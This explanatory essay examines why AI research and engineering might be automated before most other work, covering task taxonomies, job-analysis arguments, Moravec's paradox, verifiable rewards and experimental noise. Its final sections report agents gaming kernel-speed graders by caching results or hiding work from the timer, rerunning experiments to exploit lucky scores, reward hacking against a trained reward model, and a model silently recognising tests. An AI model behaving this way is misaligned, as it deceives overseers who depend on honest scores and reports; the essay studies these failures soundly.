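# Why AI research and engineering might be automated before most other work

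## The claim and the work it is about

AI research and engineering (AI R&D) is the work of designing, building, training and testing AI systems, from choosing ideas to running the hardware. Thousands of people do this work at frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models. These companies now want AI to do it, and many researchers expect them to succeed before AI takes over most other work.

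Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, put the expectation into a single sentence: AI R&D "may well be automated before most other work". The paper has 22 authors. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped found modern machine learning, and also Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose employers are the ones doing the automating. Most of the paper concerns what would happen afterwards, so the claim about order gets four short reasons and little defence:

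- The work is mostly digital. Researchers read, write code, start experiments and study the results on a computer, so an AI system needs no hands to do it.
- Much of it has clear measures of success. A change to a model raises the model's score or it doesn't, and a program can often do the scoring.
- Automating it would give a company a major edge over its competitors in the AI industry.
- AI companies have better data on their own work than on anyone else's, and they employ the experts in it.

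Other people who expect the same order have added further reasons. One is that AI researchers are highly paid. The first AI systems able to do a whole desk job may be expensive to run, so it makes sense to use them first where human workers cost the most. Ability also seems to matter unusually much in research. An exceptionally clever researcher may produce many times what an average one does, which is probably not true of architects, so a model that reasons well but is clumsy at other things would be most valuable in a research job. Mistakes are also easier to tolerate in research, because a bad idea wastes an experiment and the best idea is what counts in the end, whereas a surgeon has to be right nearly every time. Finally, AI research is lightly regulated, and few rules require a human to do any given part of it.

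### How companies train a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts. In the first stage, pre-training, a training program splits enormous amounts of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the model assign a probability to every possible next token. The penalty, called the loss, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The program then calculates how each parameter contributed to the loss, adjusts them all slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

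The resulting model can continue a text but is not yet very good at following requests, so companies train it further on examples of good answers and through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and the training program adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. In mathematics and coding, a program can often compute the score by itself, by checking the answer or running tests. Researchers call such a score a verifiable reward, and Chan and colleagues write that recent progress in both fields has relied on such feedback. A large training run can take three months or more.

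An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. An agent asked why a training run crashed may open the log, find the error, edit a line of code, start a short test run and check that the crash is gone, all without human help.

All of this takes computing power, or compute, which AI research uses in two ways. Inference compute is used to run a trained model, whether for a paying customer or for a researcher with a dozen agents. Experiment compute is used to train and test models to learn which ideas work. Chan and colleagues show why the difference matters with a rough calculation. They estimate that OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that a model uses about 5 × 10⁵ tokens to do a person's working day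 of research tasks. If expert-level AI takes no more compute to run than today's models, that is enough for twenty million artificial researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

Those twenty million would not add any compute for experiments. Aschenbrenner (2024), whose essay *Situational Awareness* did much to popularise the idea of automated AI research, acknowledged that they might spend their time waiting for experiments to finish, but he expected them to find ways of using the same chips at least ten times as effectively.

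### More than sixty tasks

Economists who study automation usually break jobs down into tasks, and for the United States they take the tasks from O*NET, a database of about 1,000 occupations. O*NET describes AI work too broadly to help much here. Its closest entry is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first task listed is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything an AI engineer does.

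Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is a first attempt at a finer breakdown. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, listed more than sixty tasks and grouped them into six phases of the research cycle. OpenAI has since used these phases to sort what its own researchers ask agents to do, and high-level planning made up very little of it. The middle column below follows the one-line summaries of the phases in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

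| Phase | What it covers | A task in it |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Choose whether to scale up a new post-training recipe |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Work out an experiment that would test a hypothesis |
| Build | Code and datasets | Write the code for the experiment |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Watch a training run, notice that it is going wrong and bring it back |
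| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Explain a result that nobody expected |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Write a memo with the main takeaways |

Epoch AI split a task in two when AI might automate one part much earlier than the other. It also went into more detail on tasks that require research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas to pursue and which results to trust, because people disagree about how soon AI will have it.

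*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with lab staff, academics and officials, divides the work by role instead. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and allocate compute. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs, make things run faster and assemble datasets. In practice the two jobs overlap.

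Their definition of AI R&D is wider than most because it includes designing and manufacturing better chips. Running a chip factory is far from digital work, and hardware improvements require years of construction, so the first of the four reasons for expecting AI R&D to be automated before most other work holds only if the term covers just the software side.

### From an idea to a training run

A made-up but ordinary example shows how the phases fit together. A researcher suspects that her company's training text contains too many near-copies of the same web pages, and that removing them would give a better model for the same compute. Somebody first has to decide that testing this is worth a few weeks of her time and the use of some of the lab's chips.

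To make the test fair, she will train small models in pairs, one on the old text and one on the filtered text, with equal compute, and compare their losses on text that neither has seen. Next she has to build the filter, which must process a vast collection of documents without discarding useful material, and the code for the comparison. Writing this code is usually the slow part. The eight researchers in Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* described their work as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result, in which hypotheses come quickly and implementation takes most of the time.

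Then she runs the test on small models of several sizes, because they take little compute to train. As compute grows, loss tends to fall along a smooth curve that researchers call a scaling law, roughly *L*(*C*) = *L*₀ + *aC*^(−*b*), where *C* is the compute and *L*₀, *a* and *b* are constants that she fits to her results. She fits one curve for the old text and one for the filtered text, extends both to the size of the company's next big model, and checks whether there is still a gap between them. Aschenbrenner says that most AI research works this way, and that a good deal of compute then goes into larger runs that check the extrapolation.

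The check is there because extrapolation can mislead. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high compute and fairly small ones at low compute, so a researcher who looked only at tiny models could easily have underrated it. (All the same, its inventors needed just eight chips and a few days to train the original.)

If the gap persists in a larger run, the filter becomes a candidate for the core training run, which produces the company's next model. There it has to work alongside other teams' changes. Engineers test the combination at scale, write evaluations for the finished model, and watch for bugs and unsafe behaviour during the run. OpenAI notes that a failure at any of these steps can delay the whole loop. The researcher also writes the memo that persuades her colleagues. An agent could probably have written her filter, but suspecting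 the near-copies or knowing when to distrust the curve is a different kind of task. "Automating AI R&D" can refer to either kind.

### Readings of the claim

Epoch AI's list rates each task from 0 to 5, based on the researchers' own judgement of how far current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task while a person directs the work. At 4, it does most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement. Task automation means a high rating on some tasks while people still do other parts of the job. Full automation means that AI does every part at least as well and as cheaply as the people who held the job. This may differ from a 5 on every listed task, because the tasks may change. For example, AI systems might not need memos, and people might have a new task of checking the AI systems' work.

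Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic that show why it matters whether a claim about automation refers to one task or a whole job. AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company approved in January 2025, and over 80% by May 2026. Yet in August 2026 AI was completing only 26% of Anthropic's R&D work with no more than high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. The claim that AI has already taken over AI R&D at Anthropic, ahead of most other work, is therefore largely true of writing code but false of the whole job. About three quarters of the work still needed closer human involvement, and the remaining quarter still had a human supervisor.

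The meaning of "most other work" matters just as much. If it means all other work, AI R&D has a big lead, because so many jobs involve physical tasks such as lifting, driving, cooking or touching patients. Aschenbrenner imagined people getting their hair cut just as before while AI did AI research. If it means other work done at a computer, such as accounting or translation, the lead is smaller, and the argument has to rest on other reasons. The Anthropic code figure is also weaker evidence for this narrower claim. Programmers at banks and game studios can use the same models, so a high share of AI-written code may show that programming is ahead of other desk work without showing that AI R&D is ahead of other programming.

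It also matters whether "automated" means that AI could do the work or that it does. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. Scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, have risen quickly, but it is unclear how far they translate into productivity when people try to use the tools in real work. Among the reasons to expect AI R&D to be automated early, digital work and clear measures of success mainly affect what AI will be able to do, while high salaries, light regulation and the competitive edge mainly affect how soon anyone will put it to use.

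The strongest version of the claim is that AI will do all of AI R&D in everyday practice while most other desk jobs still need people. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett reject this version in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, arguing that an AI able to do a researcher's whole job could also do most other jobs. Even if they are right, AI could still take over large parts of the research job unusually early.

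## Arguments from what the job requires

One way to predict which jobs will be automated first is to study the jobs instead of AI systems. You list the tasks in each job and compare what they require of whoever does them. People made such arguments about AI R&D well before agents were good enough to test.

### Work done at a computer

The simplest argument is that AI R&D happens on computers, so slow progress in robotics can't hold it back. Once one system can do the work, a company can run as many copies as its chips allow, each on its own experiment or piece of a program. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* lists several research chores that people do by typing, such as hunting for bugs, spotting odd results in data and raising the alarm when an experiment goes wrong. A lab can therefore record its own researchers doing this work and train a model to imitate them.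 Finally, engineers can undo most mistakes. If an agent breaks the code overnight, somebody can use version-control software to restore the previous day's version in the morning.

However, copies help only if the work can be divided. A comment on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post about software engineering (SWE), attributes much of AI's success on very long tasks to how easily those tasks split into pieces for workers who know little about the whole. For example, one agent can write a payroll program's tax calculation while another lays out the payslips. Finding out why a new model is worse at arithmetic than the last one is harder to divide, because each check depends on the result of the previous one. Keystrokes also leave out whatever the researcher worked out in her head or settled in conversation with a colleague. And restoring yesterday's code doesn't recover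 the chip time that a faulty training run used.

The bigger problem is that other desk work shares these advantages. An accountant's software logs every entry and lets her reverse it. A thousand copies of a support agent can answer a thousand customers at once, and they need to coordinate less than a thousand researchers would. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) cites an estimate that jobs people can do from home account for 46% of US wages, which it puts at about $7.4 trillion a year. AI R&D is a small fraction of that, and the argument gives little reason to expect it to be automated before the rest.

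### Erdil and Barnett's task lists

In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett doubt the claim because they dispute that a scientist's job is mostly reasoning. If the job consisted only of having ideas, analysing data, coding and doing mathematics, models that are good at reasoning might well automate science before everything else.

To check this, they took the 14 tasks that the O*NET database lists for medical scientists and asked whether each needs only abstract reasoning, meaning purely linguistic, logical or mathematical ability of the kind used in writing reports, coding or proving theorems. They guessed that six tasks qualified: standardising drug dosages, teaching, writing journal articles, writing grant applications and two kinds of advising. Of these, only standardising drug dosages is among the five tasks that the database ranks as most important. The other four are handling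 toxic materials safely, evaluating the effects of drugs and microorganisms, planning and directing studies, and preparing and analysing tissue samples.

They then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations into those that need only abstract reasoning, those that need complex computer use but no physical presence, and those that need physical presence. Much of the work needed more than abstract reasoning. Erdil and Barnett conclude that an AI able to do all of a researcher's job would have to operate ordinary software, coordinate with a team, keep a complex project on course for a long time and handle equipment. They argue that by the time AI can do all this, it will probably have automated a large share of more routine jobs across many industries.

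The labels are guesses, and some are odd. Planning a study isn't labeled as abstract reasoning, but advising health departments on safety standards is, even though it surely takes some skill with people.

A medical scientist is also a poor stand-in for an AI researcher. Of the eight tasks that failed the test, three clearly require physical laboratory work: handling toxic materials, preparing tissue and operating instruments such as electron microscopes. AI researchers do nothing like this. The closest task on Epoch AI's list of AI R&D tasks is maintaining large clusters of chips, and much of that is also done at a keyboard.

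For AI R&D, then, the objection has to rest on tasks that need only a computer but take more than reasoning. It carries over rather well, because planning studies, developing new methods and investigating the causes of disease all failed the test and have close counterparts in AI research, where somebody has to choose experiments, devise training methods and find out why a model misbehaves. Epoch AI makes a similar point about benchmarks when it distinguishes fine-tuning a small model from coordinating five projects at once, with a million lines of code and no clear criterion for success.

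AI researchers' accounts of their work suggest that AI could take over a large part of it without taking over all of it. In Epoch AI's interviews, some participants' descriptions of their tasks implied that agents able to pass a set of proposed tests might automate half of their working hours. Two participants objected that real research relies on harder and more open-ended tasks than the tests include.

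Erdil and Barnett's conclusion about order also depends on the assumption that the jobs they expect to be automated first require only some of the skills that research requires. If a bookkeeper's skills are a subset of a researcher's, any AI that can replace the researcher can also replace the bookkeeper, and probably could have done so earlier. The assumption is plausible for many desk jobs but not for retail work, one of their examples of a common job, because stocking shelves requires the same physical abilities that they say make medical research hard to automate. So the argument can support the claim that other desk work will be automated before AI R&D, but not that all ordinary work will be.

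Even for desk work, this argument assumes that an AI system either has a skill or lacks it, but jobs also differ in how reliable that skill has to be.

### Rare successes and cheap failures

Suppose a model has a really good research idea once in every hundred attempts and is useless the other 99 times. It would still be valuable to a lab, because its chance of having at least one good idea in 300 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Surgery requires much more reliability. If a model got 99 operations in 100 right, its chance of getting through 300 without a disaster would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a hospital shouldn't let it operate on patients.

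Payroll, like surgery, has to be reliable, because employees expect every payslip to be right. If AI is occasionally brilliant before it is dependable, it could be useful in research before it can run a payroll, even though payroll is intellectually much easier. The bookkeeper's skills are then no longer a subset of the researcher's, because having ideas doesn't require the same reliability.

The argument depends on somebody being able to tell the good ideas from the bad ones. At these odds, 300 attempts yield about three good ideas. If all three pass a small test, but so do 5% of the 297 bad ones, about 18 ideas get through, and 15 of them are bad. Rejecting those takes bigger experiments or a person with good judgement. A bad idea that fails in a small experiment wastes little work, but one that gets into the company's next big model can waste months.

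Much of the job also depends on avoiding mistakes rather than finding the best idea. For example, one unnoticed bug in the code that prepares training data can ruin a whole comparison. Michael Kremer's O-ring model in economics describes this kind of work, and Economic Innovation Group's *The Last Ten Per Cent* applies it to automation. In the model, production depends on several essential tasks, and doing one badly reduces the value of the whole effort. The simplest version multiplies the qualities of the tasks together: *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ, where 1 is perfect. An agent that does nine tasks perfectly and the tenth at 0.2 then delivers a fifth of the full value, although its average score is 0.92.

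The "best result counts" argument applies much better to choosing ideas than to building and running things. Yet OpenAI's researchers ask agents for very little high-level planning, and AI has taken over more of the coding than of any other part of the job. Tolerance for bad ideas therefore probably doesn't explain the automation seen so far.

Research also seems to reward exceptional ability more than most jobs do. A bookkeeper two standard deviations above average, roughly in the top 2%, can't do much better than a competent one, because a competent bookkeeper already gets the books right. A researcher that far above average may be vastly more productive than a competent one.

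The evidence for a large gap between typical and top researchers is thin. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) describes the gap as something people acknowledge anecdotally. He concludes that a large gap is a sign that the work is easy for AI.

### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or checkers fairly easily, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perception and movement. He argued that natural selection has had a very long time to perfect perception and movement, so people do both superbly and without effort. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, and people are still bad at it, so they wrongly assume that the tasks that require it are hard in themselves.

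Erdil added some arithmetic to this argument. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells. Storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, while by his estimate the human genome holds only about 400 megabytes. Genes therefore can't specify every connection, only the brain's general design, some basic instincts and a way of learning. Each person has to learn the rest. Erdil estimates that a brain performs between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations by the age of 30. The leading AI systems of 2024 already used more computing than that, and much more data, yet people beat them at many things. He infers that the brain must have better algorithms for those things. Evolution would have found such algorithms mainly for old skills that made a large difference to survival and reproduction, such as seeing and moving, rather than for recent skills that made little difference,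 such as algebra.

Skills that evolution has perfected also vary little between people. One mathematician may easily be ten times as productive as another, while no one's metabolism is ten times as efficient as a neighbour's. Erdil therefore suggests, as a rough signal, that the more the best people outperform the median person with equal training, the earlier AI should manage the task. On this basis he expected AI to automate the abstract reasoning in science early, including in AI research, but he expected the same of software engineering, novels, music, digital art and much of senior management. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later because it demands dexterity.

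If he is right, a very capable model would be worth most, and should also be easiest to build, for work in which the best people far outperform the average. Both are reasons to expect such work to be automated early.

But this prediction covers only the abstract parts of research. Four months later, in his article on timelines, Erdil used the same paradox as a reason to expect slower automation of whole jobs. He estimated that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the kind of work done by Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes reports. AI's advantage shrinks as it moves to tasks that brains do well. He also argued that real research jobs are messy in ways that the phrase "writing code and interpreting experiments" leaves out, so AI R&D shouldn't be much easier to automate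 than remote work in general.

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, applied Erdil's earlier reasoning to the whole US labour market. Three language models rated about 19,000 O*NET tasks from 0 to 2 on each of four factors: how much human performance varies, how much data exists, how far the task depends on knowledge that people can't easily put into words, and whether the brain has better algorithms for it. Schaal averaged the ratings for each job, giving core tasks double weight. Management, technical and scientific jobs scored highest as groups, and construction, agriculture and maintenance scored lowest, but the highest-scoring individual jobs included online merchants, logistics analysts and graphic designers. So although the index is built on Moravec's paradox, it gives little reason to expect AI to automate research before other desk work.

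The exercise also shows a risk of using language models as judges. One of the three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave high scores to many jobs with "technician" in the title, which is probably why pharmacy technicians ranked in the top five. Erdil and Barnett used only one model to sort their 12 occupations.

Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, doubts that the paradox is true. He writes that nobody has sampled tasks and compared how hard each is for people and for AI. Many tasks are easy for both, such as playing tic-tac-toe, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. AI researchers leave these out because they find them uninteresting, so what remains looks like a paradox. The paradox has also failed as a forecast. Computer vision was a standard example of a skill that was easy for people and hard for machines until AI performance at recognising objects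 improved sharply in about 2012.

Narayanan thinks the type of setting matters more than the evolutionary age of the skill. Chess has fixed rules, and a program can play millions of games and learn immediately who won each one. Nobody can grade millions of legal arguments that quickly. If he is right, the prospects for automating AI R&D depend on how much of the work gives quick and accurate feedback.

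### What a list of tasks leaves out

Predictions based on job analysis have a poor record. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* notes that Frey and Osborne predicted in 2013 that computerisation would depend on programmers' ability to plan for every contingency, and that later developments in AI overturned this prediction. Schaal's scores correlate negatively with Frey and Osborne's and with two other indices that predate large language models, so jobs that the older indices rated as safe tend to be rated as exposed in Schaal's.

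A task list also describes how people do the job today. Epoch AI acknowledges that AI might make progress by routes that don't resemble human AI R&D, and a list of human tasks would miss those routes. The share of tasks that AI can do also doesn't translate directly into lost jobs. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* warns that people who hear that a job is "80% exposed" wrongly picture 80% of it disappearing. A researcher who no longer writes her own code may spend more time on the parts of the job that AI does badly.

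Job analysis is better at identifying what an AI system would need to do a job than at predicting which desk jobs will be automated first, because the order also depends on what companies choose to work on. It supports two fairly firm conclusions about AI R&D: automating the software side doesn't require robots, and skill at abstract reasoning won't be enough to automate all of the work. Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* treats technical requirements as one of several factors that affect the order, along with investment and the speed of adoption, and suggests that people may be able to change the order deliberately.

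One forum reply to Erdil largely accepts that AI R&D is no easier to automate than other remote work. The writer still expects it to be automated first, because AI companies will try to automate it first and know it best. A commenter on the Epoch AI article argues that they would try this first because money spent on automating one narrow task could instead go towards artificial researchers that would automate thousands of others. Erdil and Barnett, by contrast, think AI companies will make more money from ordinary office work.

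## How machine learning experiments give automatic feedback, and where they do not

If Narayanan is right that AI improves fastest where feedback is quick and accurate, AI research has a clear advantage, because many of its experiments produce a number that a program can compute. A company can use these numbers to train a model, and an agent can use them while it works to discard changes that don't help. Both uses depend on how long the experiments take, how much they cost, and how reliable the numbers are.

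### Training on answers that a program can check

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the best-known example of training with verifiable rewards. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how they trained R1-Zero, the first version of the model, while skipping the usual stage in which a model imitates good answers. Each step of the training went roughly like this:

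1. The training program picks 32 questions in mathematics, coding or logic.
2. The model writes 16 attempts at each question.
3. A program checks every attempt and gives it a reward.
4. The program compares each attempt's reward with the rewards of the other attempts at the same question.
5. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

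Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* explains that R1-Zero earned a reward of 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for any other. It could also earn a reward for laying out its reasoning in the right format.

The comparison in step 4 uses the formula *A* = (*r* − mean) / SD, where *r* is the attempt's reward and the mean and standard deviation (SD) are those of its group. Suppose the model makes 8 attempts and 2 pass. The mean is 0.25 and the SD is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each pass gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. These numbers determine how strongly the program pushes the model towards or away from each attempt. If only 1 of the 8 passes, it gets +2.65, so a rarer success has a larger effect.

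If all 8 attempts fail or all 8 pass, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs questions that the model can already solve occasionally. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two later variants. DAPO drops questions that no attempt solves, and Dr. GRPO no longer divides by the standard deviation, which would make the numbers in the first example +0.75 and −0.25.

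Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to write much longer answers and check its own work, although nobody had trained it on examples of either. Guo and colleagues conclude that this kind of training needs hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute, rather than large amounts of human annotation.

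### Scores in AI research

AI research produces many numbers that could serve as rewards. A program can measure a model's loss on unseen text, its accuracy on test questions, its training time, and its memory use, and can check whether new code passes its tests.

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), a language model proposed research ideas, and an automated system wrote the code for each one and ran the experiment. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), the reward for such a set-up is accuracy for ideas about post-training (the training that follows pre-training), 1/loss for ideas about pre-training, and 0 if the experiment fails to run.

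The researchers used these results for evolutionary search and reinforcement learning. In evolutionary search, the system proposes new ideas based on the ones that scored well. Within ten rounds, it found a post-training method that reached 69.4% accuracy, against 48.0% for the standard method, and a recipe that cut the training time of a small language model from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. Reinforcement learning worked less well. It improved the average idea but not the best one, which matters more in research, because the model settled on simple ideas.

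The experiments also took a lot of computation for a training signal. One batch of pre-training ideas occupied 1,024 GPUs (the chips that do most AI training), eight for each of 128 ideas, even though the models were tiny. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of DeepSeek's article, reports that training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs. The table below compares this with other experiments, and its last column shows how many of each kind a researcher could run one after another in 90 days.

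| Experiment | Time for one result | Hardware | Results in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test of a piece of code | Seconds | An ordinary processor | Over a million |
| Training a very small language model | About 36 minutes | 8 GPUs | 3,600 |
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero | About 198 hours | 512 GPUs | 10 |
| Frontier training run | 3 months or more | A far larger cluster | 1 at most |

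Many useful experiments fall between the second and third rows and take hours or days. Running them in parallel produces more results in the same time, but it requires more chips and doesn't help when one experiment depends on the results of another.

Even fairly short delays in feedback can matter. Guo and colleagues did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run, and they say this is why R1 was not hugely better at it than DeepSeek's previous model. So AI research gives fast feedback on code and small experiments, but not on the training runs that ultimately determine whether a new model is better.

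### Noise and lucky winners

If a researcher trains the same model twice on the same data, the two copies usually get different scores, because chance affects the starting parameters, the order of the data and the text the model generates during a test. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured this variation by repeating its training and changing only the seed, the number that sets these random choices. The variance between runs was about twice the sampling variance that researchers usually report.

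To tell a real improvement from luck, researchers have to repeat the experiment. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, use the standard formula for the number of runs that each method needs:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (SD / gain)² ≈ 15.7 × (SD / gain)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. If scores vary between runs by a standard deviation of 1 point, detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 16 runs of the old method and 16 of the new one. Detecting a gain of half a point takes about 63 of each.

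Labs can easily afford to repeat a small experiment 32 times, but they won't repeat a frontier run that many times. Thirty-two runs of the 36-minute model take about 154 GPU-hours. Thirty-two runs on the scale of R1-Zero would take more than 3 million GPU-hours and cost about $6.5 million at the rental price that DeepSeek assumes.

Researchers often don't repeat experiments even when they could. According to *SERA* (2026), improvements in research on coding agents are typically 1 to 3 points, while the median standard deviation in its own experiments was 1.2 points. In one of those experiments, one setting scored higher with two seeds and another scored higher with a third.

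An agent's test scores vary from run to run even without retraining. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran several agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. In one example, two runs began with the same 93 tokens and then diverged over a trivial choice of words. One then searched a single file and the other a whole directory, and only the second fixed the bug.

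Choosing the best of many results makes the problem worse. Suppose an agent tries ten changes that have no effect, and scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the best of the ten will score about 1.5 points above the mean, and the best of 100 would score about 2.5 points above it. An agent that runs hundreds of experiments and keeps the highest score will find apparent improvements even if none of its changes help. Some agents have rerun experiments to exploit this.

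Zeng and colleagues show how much of an apparent gain can be luck. They studied systems that improve an agent by rewriting its instructions without changing the underlying model. They generated 100 sets of instructions and tested them on command-line tasks. A randomly chosen set had a success rate of 49.2%, and picking the best set for each task appeared to raise it to 61.8%. But about nine points of that rise would have appeared even if all 100 sets had been equally good, so only a little over three points were real.

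The usual ways of choosing between sets of instructions couldn't find those three points. Given two sets, methods based on test scores or a language model's judgement picked the better one only 45% to 50% of the time, no better than tossing a coin. So the system had produced good ideas, but the feedback was too noisy to identify them. This is a serious problem for the argument that a lab can simply generate thousands of ideas and use experiments to find the good ones.

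When experiments take little compute, an agent can check whether its best results were due to chance by rerunning them with new seeds. The number of reruns needed probably depends on the kind of work. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) repeated an agent's attempts to improve scientific machine-learning models and found that gains from better engineering were fairly stable from run to run, while gains that depended on a new insight varied more.

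### From small models to large ones

If experiments on small models were a reliable guide to large ones, the slow feedback from frontier runs would matter much less.

The evidence is mixed on whether small training runs can show which data is best for training a large model. Teams normally train a small model on each dataset with identical settings to keep the comparison fair. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that a minor change to those settings can reverse the conclusion about which dataset is better, because different datasets work best with different settings. When the small runs used a lower learning rate, meaning smaller adjustments at each step, their results correlated strongly with those of large, fully tuned runs across 23 data recipes.

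*From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) chose data recipes using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and tested seven of them on a 7-billion-parameter model. The top two swapped places and the third fell to fifth, but recipes that did well on the small model mostly stayed competitive.

Optimizers, the rules that turn a model's errors into changes to its parameters, seem harder to judge. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) cites a study of models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, which found that the gains from one family of optimizers shrank as the models grew. The ranking of optimizers also changed with the length of training, so researchers could pick the wrong one after a short run, even with the right kind of model.

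Improvements found on small models do sometimes work on larger ones. Fortune (2026) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try to speed up the training of a small language model. In two days it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model, which then trained 11% faster. DeepSeek also tried its method on a model with 30 billion parameters before training R1-Zero, which has 660 billion.

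Small experiments are therefore good at eliminating bad ideas but less good at ranking promising ones. Karpathy's larger model was still fairly small, and results are less predictable across a jump to frontier scale. Chan and colleagues leave open whether experiments will need more and more compute as frontier models grow. If they do, automatic feedback will become slower and more expensive for frontier models, where it is most valuable.

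### Reward hacking

A score can also be precise, repeatable and wrong. Reward hacking means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

Agents can cheat even on tasks that should be almost ideal for automatic scoring, such as writing fast GPU kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. A grader only has to check that the output is right and measure how long the kernel took. Agents working on *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark of kernel speed, still found several ways to cheat. Some computed the result once during the correctness check, stored it, and returned the stored copy during the timed run. Others moved the work to a background process that the timer didn't cover.

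The benchmark's developers responded by randomising the inputs and clearing the GPU's cache before each timed run. New tricks kept appearing, so a person still reviews any solution that would set a new record. If a measure as simple as speed needs a human reviewer, a lab can't expect vaguer scores to be reliable without one.

One way to detect hacking is to keep a second set of tasks hidden from the agent. *SpecBench* (2026) defines the "hacking gap" as the relative improvement on the visible tasks minus the relative improvement on the hidden ones. If an agent raises its visible score by 40% and its hidden score by 10%, the gap is 30 percentage points. This method works only if someone can build hidden tasks that capture what the lab wants.

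Hacking is a bigger danger when the grader is a trained model. To make R1 more helpful in ordinary conversation, Guo and colleagues trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When they trained R1 against this model for too long, the reward kept rising while R1's performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, fell. They therefore used such rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning. Rewards that a program computes can fail in a similar way. In *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide to reinforcement learning on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) recalls a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

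### Parts of AI research without a good score

Kernel speed, training time and coding ability all have obvious scores. For other parts of AI research, nobody has agreed on what to measure.

One forecaster rated ten areas of AI research on seven factors, including the quality of feedback, the need for new insight and the cost of experiments. Improving agents' tools and making training more efficient were rated the easiest to speed up with AI. Alignment theory, the study of what it would take for an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, came last, largely because progress is so hard to recognize. Better pre-training algorithms have a very clear measure of progress, the loss, but they also scored poorly for a capability area because testing them takes so much compute. The ratings are guesses made after about a week's work, but the reasons for them are plausible.

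In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) argues that automation will favour research on capabilities over research on alignment. Tests can check a model's code automatically, and the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose from around 20% in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026. It is much harder to score whether a model is honest or would accept correction from people. Alignment researchers also have to settle conceptual questions that they cannot answer by experiment, such as what a model should do when two people with authority over it give conflicting instructions.

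A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Lermen cites Anthropic's examination of its Mythos model, in which probes of the model's internal activity found signs that it recognised the test in 29% of transcripts, although it mentioned this in only about 1%. A good safety score may therefore show only that a model behaves well in tests.

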